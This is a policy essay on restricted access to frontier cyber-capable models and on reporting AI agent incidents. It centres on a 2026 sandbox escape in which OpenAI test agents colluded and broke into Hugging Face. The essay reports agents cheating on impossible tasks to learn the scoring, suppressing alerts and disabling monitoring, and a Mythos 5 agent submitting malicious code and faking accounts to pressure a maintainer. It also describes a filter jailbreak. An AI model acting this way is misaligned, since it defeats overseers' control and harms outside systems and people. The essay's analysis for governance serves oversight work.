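Monitoring catches some of what the filters miss. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study jailbreaks and stop successful attacks. It admits that this policy has "real costs" with customers. If these measures fail, the developer can withdraw the model, but honest users then lose access too. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can no longer filter, monitor or withdraw the copies.

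### Project Glasswing and the offer to Europe

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations such as Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

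The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about patches has held up much better than this denial, which outside tests contradict. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on computer networks.

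The partners gained most from this first stage, though anyone who installed their updates also benefited. Organisations that Anthropic had not invited lost out, since they now knew that a tool could find their flaws but could not use it themselves.

The European Union was among them. Seven weeks after the launch, European Commission officials were still planning a trip to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile given the Commission access to a new model of its own. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the EU would "ensure" access to Mythos if necessary once its enforcement powers began in August. After the meeting, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA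 access to advanced AI security model* reports that ENISA did not yet have active access, because the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. This made access to Mythos wider than it had ever been before, and foreign defenders benefited most.

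### The order of 12 June and its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody.

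Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they obtained a number of software flaws and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same results. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but anyone with access to those models could check its claim.

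The shutdown hurt almost everyone. Hospitals and power companies in America and abroad lost access to the models, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. ENISA, which had not yet logged in to the newest Mythos, lost the chance to use it. If foreign spies had been using Fable 5, they lost it too, but an alternative soon appeared. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, and CAISI (2026) judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

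Allied governments suggested to Lutnick that approved countries or companies get access to the most advanced American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that they raised the idea at a dinner on 15 June, the first day of the G7 summit in Évian, and argued that access would help allies defend themselves against China. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement.

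On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of them American organisations. The permission extended to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, but an engineer at a power company in France could not. Lutnick could also change the list at any time, as the newsletter The State of AI notes. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the government's request, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

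The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Its new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The US government gained promises of earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with computing power for its own tests. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5.

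The one real advantage of a government acting alone is speed. If the jailbreak had given the public everything Mythos 5 could do, an order that took effect the same afternoon might have prevented serious attacks, and a coalition of nine governments would not have moved that fast. But speed helped little here because the government had not established how serious the jailbreak was. CAISI belongs to the same department that issued the order, and the UK AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. Together they could probably have reproduced the Amazon result within days, while Anthropic tightened the filter.

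Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of export law from transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model, which raises doubts about whether the order was legal. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that the United States would itself need in a crisis. Allies also had no one to appeal to, although the order had nothing to do with their conduct.

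### What an access scheme would have to settle

RUSI does not object to tiers of access, but it asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. The G7's idea of trusted partners left these questions open. They would arise, for example, if a company running part of Norway's electricity grid applied to a coalition for access to the next Mythos.

The coalition first needs to decide whether to approve whole countries or individual organisations for access. Approving everyone in Norway, for example, would be quick, but Norway, like any country, has careless companies and criminals. Vetting every applicant centrally would be more accurate but much slower. A sensible compromise is for Norway's cybersecurity authority to vouch for individual organisations, such as a grid company, and for the coalition to check the authority's work if an organisation it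 approved leaks or misuses the model.

The coalition shouldn't give too much weight to an applicant's size. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the members it added in June, a major attack on the member could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a company that serves only Norway couldn't affect nearly that many, since the country has fewer than six million inhabitants, but losing the grid in January would be a catastrophe for them. The coalition could instead consider what share of a country's people an attack would affect.

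Someone then has to decide who gets access. In 2026 Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and the US government could overrule it. A coalition could have developers apply published criteria and give member governments a short period, such as ten days, to object. This would achieve little unless the US government promised how it would use its export law, because it could cancel every approval with one letter. The United States is unlikely to give up that power, but it might agree to limit emergency orders to a fixed period and consult the other members before renewing them, especially if those members offered to enforce the same access rules against their own companies.

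The grid company should have to prove that it is who it claims to be, that it has authority over the systems it wants to search, and that its computers are secure enough to keep a thief from using its account. The developer can enforce part of this by restricting the agent to the grid company's network. Nationality is a poor test by comparison, because a passport does not show whom somebody works for. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, nevertheless advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

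The coalition must also decide how quickly to expand access. Project Glasswing grew from about 50 members to about 200 in eight weeks, which is fast for a programme that vets everyone. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need such tools. If membership kept quadrupling every eight weeks, it would pass 200,000 after another 40 weeks, in March 2027. The coalition could speed this up by publishing a date on which each group gets access unless an evaluator finds a reason for delay, so that those who want a group to wait would have to justify it.

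Refusals and suspensions should both come with written reasons and a quick review by someone who did not make the original decision. A suspension is worse than a refusal for a company that has started to rely on the model. On 12 June, Anthropic received no specific details of the government's concern, so it could not easily respond.

An agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is would help. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4 that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before anyone knew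 about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A coalition could agree that only a score of 3 or 4 justifies cutting off access to a model. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored at or near 0. The developer should not do the scoring, because it loses money whenever the score is high. A government evaluator could do it, and a second evaluator from another member country could check the result.

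### How long the head start lasts

Staged access is useful only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model. The attackers' most likely source is an open-weight model, so a rough formula is:

**days to spare = lag of open-weight models − time to agree access − time to repair**

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for Epoch AI on an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so the estimated lag is six to seven months. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

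About 55 days passed between the launch of Project Glasswing and the offer of access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is a real example of how long it can take to agree access. Developers take two weeks on average to write a patch for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview has found, and users customarily get about 45 days to install it before the details become public. At that pace, repairs take about 60 days.

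| Defender | Lag | Agreeing access | Repair | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding member of Project Glasswing | 195 | 0 | 60 | 135 |
| Agency that waits 55 days for access | 195 | 55 | 60 | 80 |
| Same agency, with old systems that take five months to repair | 195 | 55 | 150 | −10 |
| Same agency with ordinary repairs, but a lag of four months | 120 | 55 | 60 | 5 |

Even 80 days to spare is not a lot, because that time has to cover the search for flaws and any wait for repairs. A shutdown like the one in June would take away another 18 days, leaving the agency in the last row 13 days late. The most useful thing a coalition could do for defenders is probably to settle the terms of access before the model is ready, which could save most of the 55 days. This would be far less burdensome than trying to hold back open-weight models for two more months.

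The four-month lag in the last row is realistic. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the lag at only 93 days in early December. At that lag, the agency in the second row would be more than three weeks late.

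Mythos provides a partial check on these estimates. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in late September, concluded that open-weight models with comparable abilities had arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, although GLM-5.3 still scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, which was released in June, on three new simulated networks. That lag of about five months, or 150 days, leaves the agency that waits for access only 35 days to spare.

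Repairs are the weakest part of the calculation, because two weeks is the time for one patch and doesn't account for the backlog. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse), who had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The security company VulnCheck found that, five months into the project, only 202 of the findings on Anthropic's public list, or 0.8%, had been fixed. The true share is probably higher, since some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it and some findings are mistakes. Companies repair their own code much faster, but for a lot of open-source software the head start ended before most of the repairs were done.

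A patch can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Forty-five days is therefore too long to leave users unprotected once such models are free to download. Developers could close much of this gap by publishing a fix and sending the update on the same day, and a coalition could fund the staff and automated testing needed to do this.

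### Countries outside the scheme

Restricting a model widens the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't. Chatham House expects the talk of trusted partners to increase fears of such a gap. RUSI thinks exclusion will push governments towards building their own models or relying on Chinese open-weight ones. Huawei already markets the Chinese model DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. An access scheme that drives countries to models with weaker safeguards could make its members less safe.

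People without access to a powerful model can still benefit from repairs made with it. When Mozilla uses Mythos to fix a flaw in Firefox, the update protects users in Freetown as well as San Francisco. This helps much less with software that only one country uses, such as the system that runs Sierra Leone's tax office, because no founding partner of Project Glasswing has any reason to search it for flaws.

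The tax office could also benefit without its own Anthropic account. With Sierra Leone's consent, a member country's cybersecurity agency could run the search and send the tax office a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The developer would have to vet one agency instead of hundreds of offices, and the model would stay under the agency's control. But the tax office would have to trust foreigners with a list of its weaknesses, which would be difficult, particularly if the agency has close ties to intelligence services. A regional body that Sierra Leone helps govern might be easier to accept. Either way, the country would need engineers to make the repairs, so the coalition would also have to pay for training.

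### When open-weight models catch up

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restricting closed models no longer keeps their capabilities away from attackers. The article appeared on 26 June, the day the United States released Mythos 5 to its list of approved companies. Events since then have mostly supported Uren's argument. Fasano and colleagues tried simple tricks on GLM-5.3 in simulated attacks, and even the least successful trick defeated its safeguards 64% of the time. In October, so many critical flaws became known that people called the month "Black October". The researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reconsidered the dangers of open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

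Restrictions can also stop defenders from getting help when they urgently need it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help investigate. American models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. A coalition should treat this as a design failure. It could vet incident responders in advance so that safeguards don't block their work during an attack.

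An access scheme can be worth having even though, as the objection says, it can't keep an ability scarce for good. Mozilla used its few months to repair hundreds of flaws that attackers with GLM-5.3 could otherwise have looked for. The best closed models have also kept improving, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 171 on Epoch AI's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Each new model gives defenders another head start, as long as they get it promptly. Restrictions on a particular model should end when a free equivalent appears, because after that they mainly inconvenience people who obey them.

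Developers of open-weight models can stage their releases too. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is about long enough to write one patch but far too short for users to install it. Sixty days would be far more useful, and Z.ai could still sell access to the model meanwhile. Z.ai would be reluctant to wait if its competitors did not, so a coalition would have to persuade several open-weight developers to accept the same delay.

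### Why biology is harder

Software engineers can send a repair to a billion devices in a few days, but nothing similar exists for the human body. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Western regulators first authorised vaccines tested in large trials about 330 days later, in December, and most of the world waited longer for its doses. Even if defenders got access to a new model immediately, and attackers took 195 days to catch up, a vaccine developed at that pace would arrive 135 days too late. The lag in biology could be quite different, since the AI Security Institute cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

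A head start of a few months also helps defenders much less against engineered viruses than against cyberattacks. An engineer with Mythos can list the flaws in a hospital's network and fix them, but a vaccine researcher cannot list every virus somebody might design. The case for withholding a model is therefore stronger when the risk is biological.

Withholding dangerous biology help also affects fewer legitimate users than withholding cybersecurity help. Hundreds of thousands of organisations have software to protect, but very few laboratories have good reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. Developers can give those laboratories special access after careful checks and block such questions from everyone else. Certain biology questions put to Fable 5 already go to a weaker model. Such restrictions inconvenience some honest biologists, and an anxious developer may block far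 too much.

Open-weight models also weaken this defence. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the biology tasks that could be used for both medicine and weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If access restrictions can only delay the spread of dangerous knowledge, governments also need safeguards outside the model.

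In biology, the best place for safeguards is the step from a computer design to laboratory work. Someone who wants to build a virus from a design usually has to obtain DNA, and the companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. Many already do, but a buyer rejected by one company can try another with lower standards. Coalition members could make these checks compulsory and refuse imports from suppliers that skip them. They could also monitor sewage for new viruses, improve ventilation in public buildings and stockpile protective equipment, which would also help against natural epidemics.

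Two-step logins, separate networks for critical machines and backups that an intruder cannot reach all limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found yet, and none of them requires a frontier model. RUSI worries that excitement over frontier models draws attention away from such basics. A hospital still waiting for access to Mythos could start on them now, and they would protect it against an attacker using any model, including one downloaded for free.

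## Reporting and responding to harm caused by agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so it was a loss of control rather than misuse. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI realised only a week after the attack ended that they were its own. Both companies later signed the Paris Declaration, which recognises the value of sharing information about serious incidents but does not require it.

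### The break-in at Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could attack computers, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. It switched off the safeguards that normally prevent cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet.

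Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' actions for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

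According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. The table shows who knew what during those weeks. Its information comes from the same report, apart from the details of Hugging Face's announcement, which come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

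| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a cyber test and advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, shuts it down, makes repairs and restarts the tests | OpenAI's responders, and the service's supplier, which OpenAI tells about the flaw |
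| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack, but OpenAI does not |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous agent and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but nobody knows whose agent it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Neither company sees the connection |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI, and the two companies compare evidence | Both companies |
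| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone |

OpenAI had two good chances to prevent the break-in, on 27 June and before it restarted the tests on 7 July. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how much the agents' messages to each other mattered.

Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. Hugging Face could block them and replace stolen passwords, but it could not switch off a model on somebody else's computers, and the police had no suspect. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and reported that it had shut down the experimental family of models by 23 July, but later found another copy running, which it shut down on 29 July. The developers who signed in Paris promised to build mechanisms that can halt their models, and this episode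 suggests that they should also keep a complete list of what is running.

### When a government runs the test

A test at the UK AI Security Institute also went wrong in July. An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. In an account published in October, the institute said that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

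Government evaluators are an obvious choice to receive companies' reports about agents because they have the technical staff to understand them. But in this case the evaluator was running the agent, so under such a system it would have been reporting to itself. A coalition should therefore apply the same reporting duty to everyone who operates an agent, including public bodies. An evaluator could send reports about its own tests to an evaluator in another member country.

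### What counts as an incident

A California law requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, still considers it strong. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, and Wiener says he worked hard to produce one the governor would sign.

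It would be better to define an incident by what the agent did than by injury, because a definition based on injury misses the most useful warnings. In June nobody outside OpenAI had suffered any harm, yet a report then could have done the most good. For example, developers could be required to report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission or escapes the environment its operator confined it to. This should also apply during tests, because evaluators often remove safeguards for them.

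The definition also needs a lower limit, because agents in training try odd things all the time and officials would soon stop reading the reports if they received one for every blocked attempt. After the break-in, METR proposed that companies systematically log agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies could report escapes and intrusions immediately and send a monthly summary of blocked attempts.

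Officials could probably manage the number of urgent reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each had 80 such incidents a year, officials would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. A small team could read those carefully, though it could investigate only a few.

### How soon to report

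The California law gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. Suppose it had covered the events at OpenAI:

- If the 15 days had started with the alarm on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the break-in.
- If they had started on 5 July, it would have been due on 20 July, when OpenAI was already working out what had happened.
- If they had started on 20 July, it would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had told the public.

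A short notice sent within 24 hours would have reached officials by 28 June or 6 July, 13 or five days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A fuller report could follow once staff understood the incident better. European cybersecurity law already requires operators of services such as power and water to give an early warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

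An early notice might not have prevented the attack. Officials who read on 28 June that staff had traced odd network activity to a cyber test might have agreed that the test could continue. The notice on 6 July would have been much harder to dismiss, because by then agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's own services. A competent official might have asked whether restarting the tests the next day was wise.

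### Who receives the report

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not who operated the agent. OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved earlier that month but not that they had attacked another company. If both had reported to the same office, somebody there could have connected the two reports that day, four days sooner than it happened. The attack was already over, so this would not have spared Hugging Face, but four days could matter a great deal in a longer attack.

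California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, while Hugging Face reported to law enforcement. Neither is ideal as the main recipient. An emergency office can coordinate help but may not have AI specialists, and a company that reports to the police may worry that it is confessing to a crime. A coalition could ask each member to name one technical office, probably its government evaluator, that is open at all hours and accepts reports from victims as well as developers. That office could bring in the police or emergency services when necessary.

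Reports may contain customers' data, details of how a company trains its models, or software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI handled one such flaw well by telling the supplier of the internal service on 6 July, a day after finding that agents had taken the service over, so that the supplier could start on a repair before attackers learned about the flaw. Security researchers have long followed this custom, but OpenAI's staff had no similar custom for deciding whom to warn about the agents themselves.

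The receiving office should get the full report, and everyone else should get only the parts they need. Hugging Face, for example, needed to know what the agents had taken but not how OpenAI had trained them. Companies will share more if officials face penalties for leaking. But companies should not be able to use confidentiality to decide what the office sees, since a developer under suspicion has reason to remove the worst parts.

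### Tracing an agent to its operator

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the agents partly through luck. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If the agents had left fewer traces, the companies might have taken much longer to find the connection.

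Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers should require systems for tracing agents before serious harm forces courts to improvise. Other researchers have proposed identity numbers for agents, which would help with ordinary accidents. For example, a dental clinic with six false bookings could look up the agent's number and complain to the right company. The numbers would help much less with agents that have escaped from a test, because those agents may not have a number or may not show it.

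A tracing request would work better for escaped agents. Hugging Face could have given its national office the times of the attack and the internet addresses involved. The office could then have asked every frontier developer to search its logs and reply within, say, 12 hours. OpenAI would have had to search on 16 July instead of waiting for its own alarm three days later. This depends on developers keeping good logs and answering honestly. It would also fail if somebody were running an open-weight model on their own computers, though if every developer quickly answered "no", investigators would at least know to look elsewhere.

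### Who may stop it

On 27 June OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if the most serious kind of alarm goes off and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to the alarm.

This rule will cause many unnecessary pauses, but they may still be worth it. Suppose 99 of every 100 alarms are false and each pause costs $50,000 in lost work. Pausing for all 100 alarms costs $5 million, so the rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than $5 million of damage from the one real incident. Because the developer pays for the pauses while much of the damage falls on outsiders, it may pause less often than it should without a requirement to do so.

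OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company reported in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Some of the monitoring therefore needs to run where the agents can't interfere with it.

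A government needs its own power to suspend an agent in case the developer refuses or doesn't respond. It could use that power too broadly, as the US government did in June when its order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everybody. An emergency order should name the model and the activity it covers, expire after a few days unless an evaluator confirms the danger, and allow a quick appeal. The case for suspending an agent before the danger is confirmed is strongest for internal tests, because hospitals and other outside users don't depend on them. For a model that the public uses, officials should first try to suspend only the customer or tool causing the problem.

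Most governments could not order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop a model, so they would have to ask an American office to act. CAISI would understand the request but has no legal power to stop a model. A coalition could make members promise to name an authority that has this power and to answer urgent requests within hours.

### Telling other countries and the public

Agents can attack systems in several countries at once. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents have attacked public information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. A country whose database is attacked needs to know what the agents took, and other countries need to know whether they use the same vulnerable software.

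In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An agreement for AI agents could be equally simple. The country that receives a serious report would send a short warning to every country with affected systems, and to all members if the agents were still active. Partnership on AI lists damage to critical infrastructure as a cross-border threat, and any sign of it would be a good reason to send a warning immediately.

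Governments may hesitate to disclose a flaw because their own intelligence agencies would like to use it, or because they don't trust every coalition member to keep it secret. The first warning can therefore omit the flaw and give only the signs of an attack, the operator's name and a telephone number. Keeping incidents secret altogether would weaken the shared evidence that Chatham House thinks the United States would need in a crisis.

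After an incident, someone independent should publish an account of what happened. METR's investigation shows both the value of such a review and the limits of a voluntary one. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside their remit, so they could not judge why staff had let the test continue. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, although Wijk and colleagues report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. They also say that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their findings.

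An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, required by law if companies would not grant it. A coalition could reserve such investigations for the few worst incidents each year and publish the results once developers had fixed the flaws.

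### Which parts exist

Little of this system is in place. California has its narrow reporting law. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped test environments. The OECD runs a voluntary reporting framework for the G7, but companies use it to describe how they manage risk in general, not to alert others to specific incidents.

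Tracing rules, regular independent investigations and a shared system for warning other countries are still proposals. Brookings wants the G7's AI standards to be enforceable. A duty to report incidents would be one of the easier standards to enforce, because when a victim comes forward, a regulator can check whether the developer had reported the incident.

### Who pays

OpenAI developed the models, deployed the agents and set their tasks, so there is little doubt that it was responsible for them. In most cases, responsibility will be harder to assign. Suppose a travel company builds an agent on another company's model, and a customer tells the agent to get her a refund from a hotel, whatever it takes. The agent breaks into the hotel's booking system and causes $1 million of damage. The developer had seen this behaviour in tests but had not disclosed it, the travel company had removed the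 requirement for a person to approve unusual actions, and the customer had been careless.

A court might hold the developer 50% responsible, the travel company 45% and the customer 5%. If each owes only its own share and the travel company is bankrupt, the hotel recovers at most $550,000 of its $1 million loss. If the law lets the hotel collect everything from any one of them, it can get the full amount from the developer, which then has to seek the others' shares from them. Contracts can shift the cost again, because the developer's terms may require the travel company to reimburse it.

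The hotel's chances also depend on what it must prove. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable precautions. Under the second rule, the hotel needs evidence about the precautions, most of which is in the companies' files. Under strict liability, it doesn't need that evidence, but a developer can be made to pay for a deployer's recklessness. This problem is worse with open-weight models, because their developers may not even know the deployer exists.

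From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules extend strict liability for defective products to AI systems. They compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under them. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

Since January, a California law called AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself in California by arguing that its agents acted on their own. A claimant still has to show that the company did something the law forbids.

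Bonta is trying to show this in the suit he filed on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges the company misled the public about its safeguards. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against a danger to the community.

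According to Boone, OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may not help much in court, since a widely known danger is easier to foresee. The decision to continue after the June alarm looks like the state's best evidence. But no court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI can point out that its staff found and repaired the July compromise before restarting the tests.

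Even if Bonta wins, the suit will not settle who pays victims. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits from the risky conduct. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

### Do lawsuits discourage candour?

A company that reports an incident may give its opponents evidence to use against it. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company about the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama had opened an investigation by late August (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). California served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta's suit later drew on OpenAI's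 own publications about agents disabling its monitoring.

In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Yet The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Other developers will have noticed that a company can avoid letters and subpoenas by keeping quiet about a similar escape, at least until somebody finds out.

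Suppose that reporting an incident leads to $30 million in legal costs on average. If the company hides it, there is a 10% chance that it comes out anyway and costs $100 million, so hiding it has an expected cost of $10 million. A company that cares only about money will hide it. A $300 million fine for concealment would raise the expected cost of hiding to $40 million, making it cheaper to report. The government could also protect reports well enough to reduce the cost of reporting to $5 million, and the company would then report even without the fine.

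OpenAI's behaviour fits the objection only partly. It went public within a day of making the connection, although California's law did not require a report. But Hugging Face had already told law enforcement and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so the connection might soon have come out anyway. Bonta claims that OpenAI later answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, the legal threat may have made OpenAI less forthcoming, or it may simply have had more to hide. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

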